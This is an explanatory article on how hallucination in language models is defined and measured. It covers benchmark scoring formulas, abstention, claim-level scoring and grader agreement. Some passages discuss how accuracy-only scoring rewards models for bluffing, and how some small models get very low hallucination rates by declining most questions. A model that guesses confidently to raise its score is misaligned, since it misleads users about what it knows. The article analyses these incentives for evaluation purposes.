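# Measuring hallucination in language models: prompt categories, repeated sampling and the reliability of average scores

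## What is a hallucination, and what does a test of it consist of?

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text which words tend to follow which, and uses this to write replies to requests. Its replies are usually fluent whether or not they are right. A *hallucination* is a statement that the model presents as true but that is false or unsupported by the source it had to work from. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) describe asking DeepSeek-V3, an open-source Chinese model, for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author, with the instruction to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because Kalai's birthday is in autumn.

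The word "hallucination" comes from psychiatry, where it means a vivid perception without an outside stimulus, and researchers have never agreed on what it should mean for a machine. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a survey by Maleki and colleagues that covered fourteen bibliographic databases and found no consistent usage. One reason is that the meaning has changed over time. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the term to work on machine translation in 2019, where it meant a translation unrelated to the original. Researchers on summarization then applied it to anything in a summary that the article did not support, even if it was true. Once models were answering questions with no article attached, it came to mean fluent text that is factually wrong.

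All of these meanings are still in use. Researchers usually measure hallucination with a benchmark, which is a standard set of prompts (test questions or instructions) and a rule for marking the answers. The resulting percentage depends first on which meaning the rule follows.

### The world and the source

Liu and colleagues open with an example in which a model is given a passage saying that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London. When asked where Holmes lives, the model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. Someone who works on summarization might call this reply a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, but someone who works on general question answering might not, because it is true.

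*Factuality* is agreement with the world. *Faithfulness* is agreement with a supplied text, such as an article to summarize or a contract to answer questions about, so a true sentence is unfaithful if the text does not support it. *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 312 papers and reports, covers failures of both kinds by defining hallucination as generated content that lacks support under the reference frame that the task states. This definition works well as long as the task states a reference frame.

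Benchmarks of short factual questions often don't specify whether a hallucination is a claim that the reference answer doesn't support or a claim that is false. Each question comes with a brief reference answer, and a grader (the person, program or model that labels the answers) compares the model's answer with it. Both definitions lead to the same label when the answer is correct with nothing added, when it is wrong, and when it is correct but adds a false detail. They differ when a correct answer adds a true detail missing from the reference, which is a hallucination only under the first definition.

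*The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the definition of hallucination matters. Three small open models each answered 300 questions from three public datasets, and a person labeled all 900 answers for factual correctness. The person found hallucinations in 38% of the answers from Google's Gemma-2-9B. GPT-5.4 labeled about 79% of the same answers as hallucinated when prompted to check whether the reference supported them, and 38% when prompted to check factual correctness. The gap is not always so wide. GPT-5.4 was the most sensitive of the seven grading models to this change of wording, and Claude Opus 4.7 labeled only about 45% of the answers as hallucinated under the first prompt.

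Liu and colleagues conclude that every test should specify three things: the reference world that decides what is true, the part of it available to the model, and which source takes precedence when two disagree. The Holmes case depends entirely on the third, because the reply is a hallucination if the passage takes precedence over the real world, but not if the order is reversed.

Some claims cannot be checked. Liu and colleagues label each claim true, false or unknown, and count only the false ones as hallucinations. Yu and colleagues fail a claim if the task requires support from a particular document and the document has none, but they do not treat failure to find evidence in an open-world search as proof that a claim is false. A benchmark that counts every unverifiable claim as a hallucination will therefore give a higher rate than one that sets such claims aside.

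### Training data as the yardstick

A third candidate for the reference is the text the model learned from. Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), who introduced the *HalluLens* benchmark, argue that factual error and hallucination are separate problems. Judging factuality requires an outside authority on what is true, which can be hard to find and sometimes controversial, while judging hallucination, in their sense, requires only the information the model had access to in training or in the prompt. They add that the remedies differ, since a model that declines to answer when unsure will hallucinate less but won't know any more facts.

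They then divide hallucinations by what the output conflicts with. An *extrinsic* hallucination is inconsistent with the training data, and the prompt can neither support nor refute it. An *intrinsic* hallucination is inconsistent with the material in the prompt.

Bang and colleagues give the example of a model whose training data ended in September 2023 and which answers that the most recent Summer Olympics took place in Tokyo. By December 2024 that was wrong, since Paris had hosted the Games, but it agreed with the training data, so they class it as a factual error and not as a hallucination. A model that praises the collection of novels at Storyhouse, a Hong Kong bookstore that does not exist, hallucinates extrinsically. In the intrinsic example, a document places the 2024 Games on Mars, and the user asks where they took place according to the document. The model answers Paris, which is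 true but counts as a hallucination because it contradicts the document.

The benchmark has three tasks for each type. Bang and colleagues built the extrinsic ones themselves and took the intrinsic ones from existing work.

| Task | Type | What the model has to do | What counts against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| PreciseWikiQA | Extrinsic | Answer a short factual question drawn from Wikipedia | A wrong or unverifiable answer |
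| LongWiki | Extrinsic | Write a paragraph or more on a Wikipedia topic | Claims without support in Wikipedia |
| NonExistentRefusal | Extrinsic | Respond to a request about an animal, medicine, business or product that does not exist | Treating the thing as real |
| HHEM leaderboard | Intrinsic | Summarize a news article | Content inconsistent with the article |
| ANAH 2.0, with reference documents | Intrinsic | Answer a question from accurate documents | Sentences that contradict the documents or lack support in them |
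| FaithEval | Intrinsic | Answer from a passage that lacks the answer, gives conflicting answers or contradicts common knowledge | An answer that does not fit the passage |

Other authors use the terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" hallucination differently. In the older usage that Huang et al. (2023) describe in *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models*, an intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source and an extrinsic one is a statement that the source cannot verify. Huang et al. proposed the terms "factuality hallucination" and "faithfulness hallucination" instead. Bang and colleagues object to this usage, but *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) still follows it. Kalai and colleagues define extrinsic hallucinations as those that contradict the training data or external reality, so the term covers both of the things that HalluLens was meant to separate.

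The HalluLens definition is also hard to apply in practice, because outsiders can rarely search a model's training data. Bang and colleagues use Wikipedia as a substitute, assuming that most advanced models have trained on it. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) describes this as a documented approximation, which seems fair. But if a model repeats an error from some other website in its training data, the PreciseWikiQA grader will mark the answer as a hallucination because it is checked only against Wikipedia. By the definition it isn't one, since part of the training data supports it. Bang and colleagues also found that PreciseWikiQA ranks models much as SimpleQA does, an earlier set of short questions meant to test factuality. In practice, then, the distinction between hallucination and factual error affects which questions belong in the test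 (none about last week's news, for example) more than how the grader treats an answer.

### Cases that remain in dispute

Definitions of hallucination differ most clearly on outdated facts. HalluLens excludes them, while *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) adopts an earlier classification that lists outdated knowledge among the causes of hallucination, and devotes one of its four question categories to it. A user who receives last year's drug guideline is misled under either definition. Excluding outdated facts makes more sense for a developer testing whether a model invents things than for a hospital checking whether the model's answers are right.

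Researchers also disagree about whether faulty reasoning counts as hallucination. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses the term "reasoning hallucination" for output that looks logical but contains misapplied logic or unsupported inferences, and reports a scheme of six error classes that includes plain calculation errors. In medicine, Pan, Jian and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine*, also count faulty reasoning as hallucination, along with false medical facts and incorrect citations. Liu and colleagues use a narrower definition. Under theirs, an agent (a model that acts on a computer) hallucinates if it reports clicking a button that is not on the page, but makes a planning error if it reads the page correctly and chooses a poor course of action.

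Much of this dispute disappears if we judge only whether the statement is false, not what caused it. Kalai and colleagues asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, and in ten trials DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3. Both answers are false whatever the cause, because the word has one D. Cases where the final answer is correct but a step leading to it is wrong are harder, because the result depends on whether the grader reads the steps.

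Definitions also differ on whether omissions count as hallucinations. *Beyond Facts* (2025) introduces the term "intent hallucination" for replies that leave out or misread part of the request, even when everything in them is accurate. *Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language Models*, a study of hospital discharge instructions, defines an omission as missing information that the patient needs and a hallucination as added information that the reference text does not support. Separating the two seems better for measurement. An omission can do as much harm as an invention, but it is not a statement, and a single rate for both would not show which error a model tends to make.

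Finally, definitions differ on how confident the model has to sound. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, would restrict the term to confident errors, because a flat assertion doesn't warn readers the way "I am not sure, but maybe" does. They reviewed 91 papers on text with "hallucination" in the title, from five major conferences between 2021 and 2025, and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of 24 first authors who answered their survey, 23 thought that hallucination and expressed uncertainty should be kept apart, but only four said their own work had done so. The survey is small, but chance is unlikely to explain so large a gap between opinion and practice. None of these definitions requires an intention to mislead. Yu and colleagues point out that hallucination and deception can produce the same false sentence, and that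 calling it deception requires evidence of goal-directed concealment.

### From one prompt to an average

The procedure is much the same whichever definition one picks, and PreciseWikiQA is a good example. Bang and colleagues start from 44,754 good-quality Wikipedia pages, sort them into ten levels of difficulty by how central each page is in the network of links, and draw 500 from each level. A language model writes a question from one section of each page and then, in a separate step, a short reference answer. The software discards the pair if the answer is longer than ten words. One of the resulting prompts is "Who relieved General Douglas MacArthur in April 1951?"

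The model under test receives only the question and produces an answer, or *generation*. A second model, here Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, acts as grader. It first checks for an abstention, meaning that the model declined to answer or said it did not know. If the model did answer, the grader compares the answer with the reference and labels it correct, incorrect or unverifiable. Incorrect and unverifiable answers count as hallucinations. Suppose the question asks who relieved General MacArthur, and the reference is "Harry S. Truman", the president who dismissed him. If the model answers "Matthew Ridgway", the general who took over the command, the grader will probably mark this as incorrect, although "relieved" can mean either "dismissed" or "replaced". A label can be wrong because the grader made a mistake or because the person or program that wrote the question did.

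Each label then becomes 1 for a hallucination or 0 otherwise, and the average is the *hallucination rate*. Benchmarks differ in which responses they include in this average. Bang and colleagues leave out abstentions, and they found that GPT-4o, a 2024 model, hallucinated in 45% of the answers it attempted. They ran the whole evaluation three times and reported the mean.

Repeating a prompt is useful because the same prompt can produce different answers. A language model writes a reply one word or word fragment at a time. At each step it gives every possible next piece a probability, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. This is called *sampling*. A setting called the *temperature* controls how much the picks vary. Near zero, the software almost always picks the most likely piece, and at higher values it picks the others more often. One different pick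 early on can change the rest of the reply, so asking the same question about a birthday three times can produce three different dates.

A single generation is therefore weak evidence of how a model handles a prompt. If five generations for the MacArthur question are labeled 0, 0, 1, 0 and 0, the model's average on that prompt is 0.2. A tester who sampled only one would have recorded either 0 or 1.

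### Two models and forty prompts

An invented study with round numbers will serve for the arithmetic from here on. A team wants to compare two models, A and B. It writes 40 prompts in five categories of eight, a *prompt category* being a group of prompts that share a subject, a task or a kind of trap, such as questions with a false premise. Both models answer the same 40 prompts, five times each. With *n* for the number of prompts and *K* for the number of generations per prompt, *n* is 40 and *K* is 5, which makes 200 answers per model. If *y<sub>ij</sub>* is the label of generation *j* to prompt *i*, a model's score is

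$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{1}{nK}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{K} y_{ij}$$

The team divides each model's number of hallucinations by all 200 of its answers, counting an abstention as 0. Model A hallucinates in 60 answers (30%) and Model B in 40 (20%).

B would rank above A on a leaderboard, but it may not be the better model. The team could have written 40 other prompts, and each of the 400 answers could have come out differently if sampled again. A buyer might still read the result as a third fewer hallucinations.

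## How are answers turned into a hallucination score?

The rates of 30% for Model A and 20% for Model B include abstentions in the denominator. If A never abstained and B abstained in more than 66 of its 200 answers, excluding abstentions would give B the higher rate without changing any labels.

### Four formulas for short answers

When the answer is a name, a date or a number, the grader can give it a single label. Let *c* be the number of correct answers, *i* the number of incorrect answers, *a* the number of abstentions and *N* the total number of questions. Suppose two models, X and Y, are each asked 100 questions. X gets 50 right and 40 wrong and abstains on 10, while Y gets 20 right and 30 wrong and abstains on 50.

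| Score | Formula | X | Y | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong per question | *i* / *N* | 40% | 30% | Y |
| Wrong per attempt | *i* / (*c* + *i*) | 44% | 60% | X |
| Wrong among non-correct answers | *i* / (*i* + *a*) | 80% | 37.5% | Y |
| Correct minus wrong | 100 (*c* − *i*) / *N* | +10 | −10 | X |

Wrong per question is the chance that a question gets a false answer. Wrong per attempt is the chance that an answer is false when the model gives one, which is the rate Bang and colleagues report for PreciseWikiQA. Wrong among non-correct answers is how often, on the questions it didn't get right, the model gave a false answer instead of admitting ignorance. Correct minus wrong is a score in which each false answer cancels out a correct one.

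All four scores depend on how often the model abstains. A model that abstains on every question has a rate of zero per question and among non-correct answers, and it scores 0 on correct minus wrong, ahead of Y. Its rate per attempt is undefined because it makes no attempts, but a model that answers one question correctly and abstains on the rest has a rate of zero per attempt. A hallucination score therefore needs accuracy (*c* / *N*) reported beside it. With accuracy and one of the four scores, a reader can usually work out the other three.

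The rate among non-correct answers can also rise when a model improves. Suppose Y now correctly answers 40 of the 50 questions on which it used to abstain, and still gets the same 30 wrong. It then has 60 right, 30 wrong and 10 abstentions. Its rate among non-correct answers doubles from 37.5% to 75%, although it makes no more mistakes and gives three times as many correct answers.

### Why accuracy alone favors guessing

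Many of the best-known benchmarks report only accuracy instead of using these formulas. Wrong answers and abstentions then both score zero, so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. For example, a model that guesses 3,650 people's birthdays without knowing them should get about ten right and 3,640 wrong, and it will rank above a model that said "I don't know" every time.

Kalai and colleagues prove that when a correct answer earns one point and everything else earns zero, abstaining is never the best choice, whatever the test-taker believes about the right answer. They examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine grade this way, giving no credit for "I don't know". In the tenth, WildBench, a language model marks replies on a ten-point scale, but an admission of ignorance may still score below a fair answer that contains a hallucination. They conclude that developers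 who train models to do well on such tests are training them to bluff, and that another specialist hallucination benchmark won't change much while the main leaderboards stay as they are.

Their remedy is an old one from school examinations, a penalty for wrong answers. If a correct answer earns 1 point and an abstention 0, they set the penalty at *t* / (1 − *t*), where *t* is a level of confidence between 0 and 1. A model that has probability *p* of being right then expects

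$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

points from answering, which is above zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. A penalty of 1 makes it worth answering at more than 50% confidence, a penalty of 3 at more than 75%, and a penalty of 9 at more than 90%. (The 2025 paper prints 2 for the 75% threshold, but its own formula gives 3.)

The size of the penalty also determines whether X or Y scores higher. At one point per mistake, X leads +10 to −10. At three points they tie on −70, and at nine points Y leads −250 to −310. So neither model can be called better here until someone decides how heavily to penalize a false answer. That depends on the use, since a wrong drug dose can do far more harm than a wrong pub-quiz answer.

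The proposal includes printing the threshold in the instructions, because a model can't adapt to a penalty that isn't stated. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) call this an "open rubric" in the version published in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. An open rubric makes it possible to test whether a model abstains more when the stakes are higher. They suggest open-rubric variants of existing benchmarks because hallucination tests rarely appear on the main leaderboards.

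The mathematics is simple and hard to dispute, but the causal claim, that scoring is why hallucinations persist, is weaker. The 2025 paper supports it with the incentive argument and the survey of ten benchmarks, but doesn't measure how much less a model would guess if the leaderboards changed. Abbott, in a critical blog post titled *"Why language models hallucinate" — according to OpenAI*, objects that Kalai and colleagues confuse producing fluent language with producing valid statements, and base their account of the source of hallucinations on that confusion. Whether or not this is right about training, it doesn't affect the point about scoring, because a program with no notion of truth would still get a higher accuracy by guessing than by abstaining.

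### AA-Omniscience

Two months after the 2025 paper, the testing company Artificial Analysis released a benchmark that subtracts a point for each wrong answer, and it cited the paper as a reason for the penalty. The benchmark, *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains: business; law; health; software engineering; the humanities and social sciences; and science, engineering and mathematics. A program built on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources, then revised or discarded those that were ambiguous, too easy or tied to the wording of one document. For example, "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" has many possible answers, so the program narrowed it to a Privy Council case decided in 2020.

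The model under test has no web search and no documents. Its instructions are to give just the answer, and to make it clear if it doesn't know or needs more context, because that is better than a wrong answer. Each model goes through the questions once. A second model, originally Gemini 2.5 Flash, then assigns one of four labels. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place, and the reference answer is 24.8:

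| Label | Symbol | Example answer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | *c* | 24.8 |
| Partially correct | *p* | 25 |
| Incorrect | *i* | 28.0 |
| Not attempted | *a* | The model is not certain without checking a source |

From here on *p* is a count of partially correct answers, no longer a probability. Jackson and colleagues define

$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p+i+a} \qquad\qquad \text{Omniscience Index} = 100\cdot\frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a}$$

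The hallucination rate is the share of non-correct answers that are wrong, and the index is the number of correct answers minus the number of wrong ones, divided by the total number of responses. Partial answers count in both denominators. Including a partial answer therefore lowers the hallucination rate slightly compared with leaving it out, and adds nothing to the index's numerator.

The hallucination score depends partly on how the grader labels borderline answers. Its instructions include a question about a version of the software library NumPy, to which the answer is 1.5.0. If a model replies "1.5", the grader labels the reply incorrect because it is right but incomplete, and it counts as a hallucination. If a model says it doesn't know who proposed a certain thought experiment, but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet, the grader labels the reply "not attempted", although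 Ginet is the reference answer. Hedged guesses like this count neither as hallucinations nor as correct answers.

When the index launched in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero: Claude 4.1 Opus, with 4.8, then GPT-5.1 and Grok 4. The next table gives the published accuracy and hallucination rate for four models, along with the other scores calculated from them. The 48% for Claude 4.1 Opus is from the launch announcement, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025). The calculation of wrong answers per attempt ignores partial answers, and the last three columns are approximate because the published inputs are rounded.

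| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong per question | Wrong per attempt | Correct minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 48% | 31% | 46% | +5 |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% | 50% | 0 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% | 58% | −6 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 81% | 49% | 56% | −10 |

GPT-5's hallucination score was 81% and Haiku's was 26%, though the two models were wrong about equally often when they attempted a question. The scores differ because Haiku, the smaller model, attempted far fewer questions. The 81% cannot be the share of GPT-5's answers that were false, because GPT-5 got 39% of the questions right. GPT-5 gave more than twice as many false answers as Haiku, but also more than twice as many correct ones.

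Rankings also varied by subject. Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, software engineering and the humanities, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and science. Grok 4 Fast, a cheaper model, ranked sixteenth overall but seventh in science.

Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that the questions are all in English, that many of the sources are from English-speaking countries, and that questions written by GPT-5 may suit models from the same family. They also note that a model refusing all 6,000 questions would score 0 and finish fourth of 36. No model came close to this at the time (the lowest attempt rate was 42%, and the next lowest 65%), but they consider cutting the penalty for a wrong answer to half a point, so that a model that answers everything and is right half the time would score 25 instead of 0.

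Under the formula of Kalai and colleagues, a one-point penalty for wrong answers makes answering worthwhile above 50% confidence, and a half-point penalty lowers that threshold to one third. The instructions give neither the penalty nor the threshold. They say that abstaining is better than being wrong, so a model that abstains at 70% confidence has followed them reasonably well, yet it scores lower on average than if it had answered. Some of the variation in abstention between models probably comes from how they interpret that sentence rather than from how well their confidence predicts whether they are right.

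### Newer scores, and two very small models

Over the following year, the highest index on the original questions rose from 4.8 at launch to 44, for GPT-6 Astra, by about September 2026. In October, Artificial Analysis replaced the question set with version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The company removed questions that had become too easy to separate the models, along with the 600 it had published earlier. It also added new questions, repaired ambiguous or faulty ones, and changed the grader to GPT-5.6 Luna. It warns that scores from the two versions are not directly comparable. Most models scored lower on the new set, although Claude Fable 5.1 rose from 43 to 46.

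On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page, Gemini 4 Carbon leads the index, now called the Net Score, with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. These results predate the November releases of GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon. Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate (4%), followed by Gemini 4 Carbon (11%) and Command A+ (14%).

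Fable 5.1's accuracy of 68% and net score of 46 imply that it got about 22% of the questions wrong, which is a hallucination rate of roughly 70%. Carbon's net score of 54 and hallucination rate of 11% imply that it got about 59% right and 5% wrong. Carbon is therefore well ahead on every formula that counts mistakes, but Fable 5.1 answers more questions correctly.

Argon's net score was not among the top three, so it was at most about 46. With a hallucination rate of 4%, that puts its accuracy at 48% or less, so it must have abstained on or only partly answered at least about half of the questions. That may well be good judgment on a hard test, but it means the 4% cannot be the chance of a false answer from a model that usually answers.

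On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page for the original questions, in the same reading from around September 2026, the lowest hallucination rate was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a model small enough to run on a phone. It comes from the Chinese laboratory OpenBMB and has one billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The next lowest rate was 12%. When MiniCPM5-1B came out in May, Artificial Analysis reported in *OpenBMB has released MiniCPM5-1B (Non-reasoning), the leading 1B open-weights model* (2026) that it declined the vast majority of the questions. Its index was −1, against −70 to −89 for other models with under two billion parameters. Together, its hallucination rate and index mean that it got at most about one question in a hundred right.

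A user on the model's page at Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, asked how it could beat the largest commercial models and called it close to an ideal system for retrieving knowledge. Someone apparently from OpenBMB replied that a small model can get such a result by frequently refusing to answer, and that the figure has to be read together with accuracy and the answer rate. OpenBMB left the result out of its own list of benchmarks.

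The larger MiniCPM5-2B has enough published figures to work through all four formulas. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave its accuracy as 8%, its attempt rate as 29% and its "non-hallucination rate" as 78%. Its hallucination rate is therefore 22%, which means it gave wrong answers to 22% of the 92% of questions it did not answer correctly, or about 20% of all questions. The index is 8 minus 20, or −12, which matches the published score. Because the model attempted only 29% of the questions, about 70% of the answers it gave were wrong, despite its 78% non-hallucination rate.

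Refusing to answer also affects a model's place in Artificial Analysis's overall ranking, the Intelligence Index. AA-Omniscience makes up 15% of the index. For this part, Artificial Analysis replaces the net score with up to 10 points for accuracy and up to 5 for one minus the hallucination rate. Under this rule, the invented model X would get 6.0 points, Y 5.1, and a model that refused every question 5.0. Still, a widely read leaderboard now gives some weight to not bluffing, which is part of what Kalai and colleagues asked for.

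### Scoring long answers claim by claim

A single label doesn't fit a biography or a medical explanation, which may contain thirty true statements and two false ones. Evaluators usually break such an answer into *atomic claims*, short statements that each contain one piece of information, and check each claim separately. A model normally does the splitting, and it has to rewrite each claim so that it makes sense alone, turning "she won it again in 1911" into "Marie Curie won a Nobel Prize in 1911". A checker, which may be another model with access to a search tool or a database, then decides whether a reference source supports the claim.

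Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) popularized this method with *FActScore*. They had models write biographies of people with Wikipedia pages, and scored each biography by the share of its atomic facts that Wikipedia supported. A model's FActScore is the average over the biographies it wrote, excluding abstentions, as in wrong per attempt. ChatGPT, then a few months old, scored 58%. That figure is now outdated, but later benchmarks have kept the procedure.

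*DAHL*, by Seo, Lim and colleagues (2024), applies this method to biomedicine. Its 8,573 questions, drawn from research papers, cover 29 categories. The DAHL Score is the average factual accuracy of the responses after splitting. As with FActScore, higher scores are better, the opposite of a hallucination rate.

*HALoGEN*, by Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025), extends the idea beyond encyclopedic facts. Its 10,923 prompts cover nine domains, including programming, summarization and scientific citation. Each domain has its own automatic verifier, a program that splits the output into units and checks them against a source suited to the domain. For generated code, the units are imported software packages, which the verifier looks up in a package index. For scientific citation, the units are references, and the verifier checks that they exist. The team collected about 150,000 generations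 from 14 models. Even the best models hallucinated a large share of their units, up to 86% in some domains. Some prompts ask for things a model should refuse to provide, such as references supporting a false claim, so whether a low response rate is good or bad depends on the domain.

The hallucination rate depends on what counts as one claim. The sentence "Marie Curie, who was born in Warsaw in 1867, won two Nobel Prizes in physics" contains one error, because her second prize was in chemistry. If a benchmark splits the sentence into four claims (her birthplace, her birth year, the number of prizes and their subject), one of the four is false and the rate is 25%. If it splits the sentence into two claims, one about her birth and one about her prizes, the rate is 50%. If it treats the whole sentence as one claim, the rate is 100%. Two benchmarks that split text differently can therefore give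 different rates for identical text, and a model that surrounds its errors with easy facts will score better when the benchmark splits text into smaller claims.

The gap widens when each answer is scored as a whole. If each claim independently has a 5% chance of being false, an answer with *m* claims contains at least one false claim with probability 1 − 0.95<sup>*m*</sup>.

| Claims in the answer | False claims | Answers with at least one false claim |
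|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 5% | 23% |
| 20 | 5% | 64% |
| 40 | 5% | 87% |

Real errors are unlikely to be independent. A model that mistakes one person for another will get several facts wrong in the same answer, so the same number of false claims will be concentrated in fewer answers. If each answer has 20 claims and 5% of all claims are false, the share of answers with an error could be as low as 5%, if every claim in one answer out of twenty is false, or as high as 100%, if each answer has exactly one false claim. A hospital using a model to write patient leaflets would therefore need both rates to know how many leaflets contain an error and how much correction those leaflets need.

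There are also two ways to average over answers of different lengths. Suppose one answer has 4 claims and another has 40, and 2 claims in each are false. Pooling all the claims gives 4 false out of 44, or 9%. Averaging the two answers' rates, 50% and 5%, gives 27.5%. FActScore and DAHL average by answer, which gives a claim in a short answer more weight than one in a long answer.

Finally, a model can lower its claim rate by writing less. A biography consisting of "Marie Curie was a scientist" has no false claims and is of no use to anyone. This is the long-answer counterpart of refusing difficult questions. The software for FActScore includes a penalty for answers with few facts. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Long-form factuality in large language models*, took a more general approach by choosing a number *K* of true claims that a reader would want. If an answer has *S* supported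 claims and *U* unsupported ones, then

$$P=\frac{S}{S+U},\qquad R_K=\min\!\left(\frac{S}{K},\,1\right),\qquad F_1@K=\frac{2PR_K}{P+R_K}$$

*P* is the share of claims that are true, *R<sub>K</sub>* measures how close the answer comes to containing *K* true claims, and the score is high only when both are high. An answer with no true claims scores zero. Suppose a short answer makes 5 claims, all true, and a long one makes 40, of which 36 are true. The short answer has the lower share of false claims, 0% against 10%. But with *K* set to 20, it scores only 0.40, while the long one scores 0.95. With *K* set to 5, the short answer scores 1 and the long one still scores 0.95. Which answer scores higher therefore depends on how much the tester thinks a reader wants to know.

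## Who decides that an answer is false, and how much do grading errors matter?

All of these scores are calculated from graders' labels, and graders make mistakes. If a grader wrongly marks 5% of sound answers as hallucinations, a model that never hallucinates will have a measured hallucination rate of 5%. When the true rate is low, false alarms can outnumber real hallucinations.

Benchmarks use four kinds of grader:

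| Grader | Cost per answer | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|
| Expert annotators | Minutes of skilled time, often from two or three people | Missing a small error in a long text; disagreeing on borderline cases |
| Exact check against a database or package registry | Almost nothing once someone has written the program | Passing a real item used in the wrong place; rejecting a valid item missing from the database |
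| Model with a reference answer or source text | A fraction of a cent to a few cents | Repeating mistakes in the reference; matching too strictly or too loosely |
| Model without a reference | About the same | Passing falsehoods that the grader would have written itself; favoring a style |

Exact checks give the most reliable labels, but they test only narrow claims. For example, HALoGEN's lookup in a package index shows whether a software package exists, not whether it does what the program needs.

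Model graders are cheap enough to use on almost anything. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, estimated that a verdict costs about $0.001 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and $0.015 with Claude Sonnet 4, or $2 to $30 for 2,000 verdicts. The cheaper model agreed with human preferences slightly more often (71.0% against 69.5%). The newest models can still be too expensive. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) used Kimi as its main grader because Claude Opus 5, which came closest to the human labels, would have cost too much to run on the whole dataset.

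### How well people agree

Bao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *FaithBench*, tested how well people and programs can spot hallucinations in summaries. They took summaries by ten models of the time and kept the passages on which five automatic detectors disagreed most. Eleven annotators, most of them specialists in hallucination detection, marked every suspect span of text, with two or three annotators per summary. The final set had 660 summaries of 66 passages. The annotators labelled each span "unwanted" (a clear hallucination), "benign" (missing from the passage but true or sensible) or "questionable", and each summary received the worst label given to any of its spans.

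The annotators first worked alone and then discussed their disagreements. Bao and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In the first round, alpha was as low as 0. After discussion, it reached 0.75 for the clear-cut labels, but only 0.58 when "questionable" was a separate category.

The borderline labels also affected the ranking. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came fourth of ten when only unwanted hallucinations counted (49% of its summaries), but joint seventh when questionable and benign ones counted too (84%). It often added things that were true but not in the passage.

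None of the detectors did much better than random guessing. The best had a *balanced accuracy* of 58%, which is the average of the share of hallucinated summaries it caught and the share of sound ones it passed. Bao and colleagues chose the passages because detectors disagreed on them, so these results don't estimate accuracy on ordinary summaries. The models are also now old.

Human annotators also miss errors. Most summarization datasets have one human label for each whole summary, and a "faithful" label is supposed to mean that the source supports every sentence. In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) had five open models check the summaries in four such datasets sentence by sentence. The human labels followed the average of the sentence labels more closely than this strict rule for all five models in two of the datasets, and for three of the five in the other two. Annotators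 seem to have passed summaries that were mostly right. Depending on the dataset, between 2% and 40% of the summaries that people had called faithful had at least one sentence that all five models flagged. A human reviewer checked 78 of these sentences and confirmed 61 as errors. The sample is small, but it suggests that a grader can lose points for catching an error that the human annotator missed.

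Agreement is even lower when people judge overall quality. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) asked language researchers to choose the better of two answers or call a tie. They kept the labels of two researchers, who agreed on 66.5% of 400 items.

### Sensitivity, specificity and F1

Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, improved on the FaithBench detectors by giving the grader examples. Their method, FaithJudge, shows a model nine other summaries of the same article with the human annotations, then asks it to judge a tenth. Balanced accuracy with OpenAI's o3-mini rose to 84%, compared with at most 69% when the same model had no examples. The method only works for articles whose summaries people have already annotated. The 84% also leaves out the benign and questionable cases, which are the hardest.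 The counts for the rest were:

| Human label | Grader flags it | Grader passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | 322 | 74 | 396 |
| Sound | 27 | 176 | 203 |

*Sensitivity*, also called recall, is the share of hallucinated answers that the grader flags, here 322 of 396, or 81%. *Specificity* is the share of sound answers that it passes, 176 of 203, or 87%. *Precision* is the share of its flags that are right, 322 of 349, or 92%. *F1* combines precision and recall into one number that is high only when both are high:

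$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

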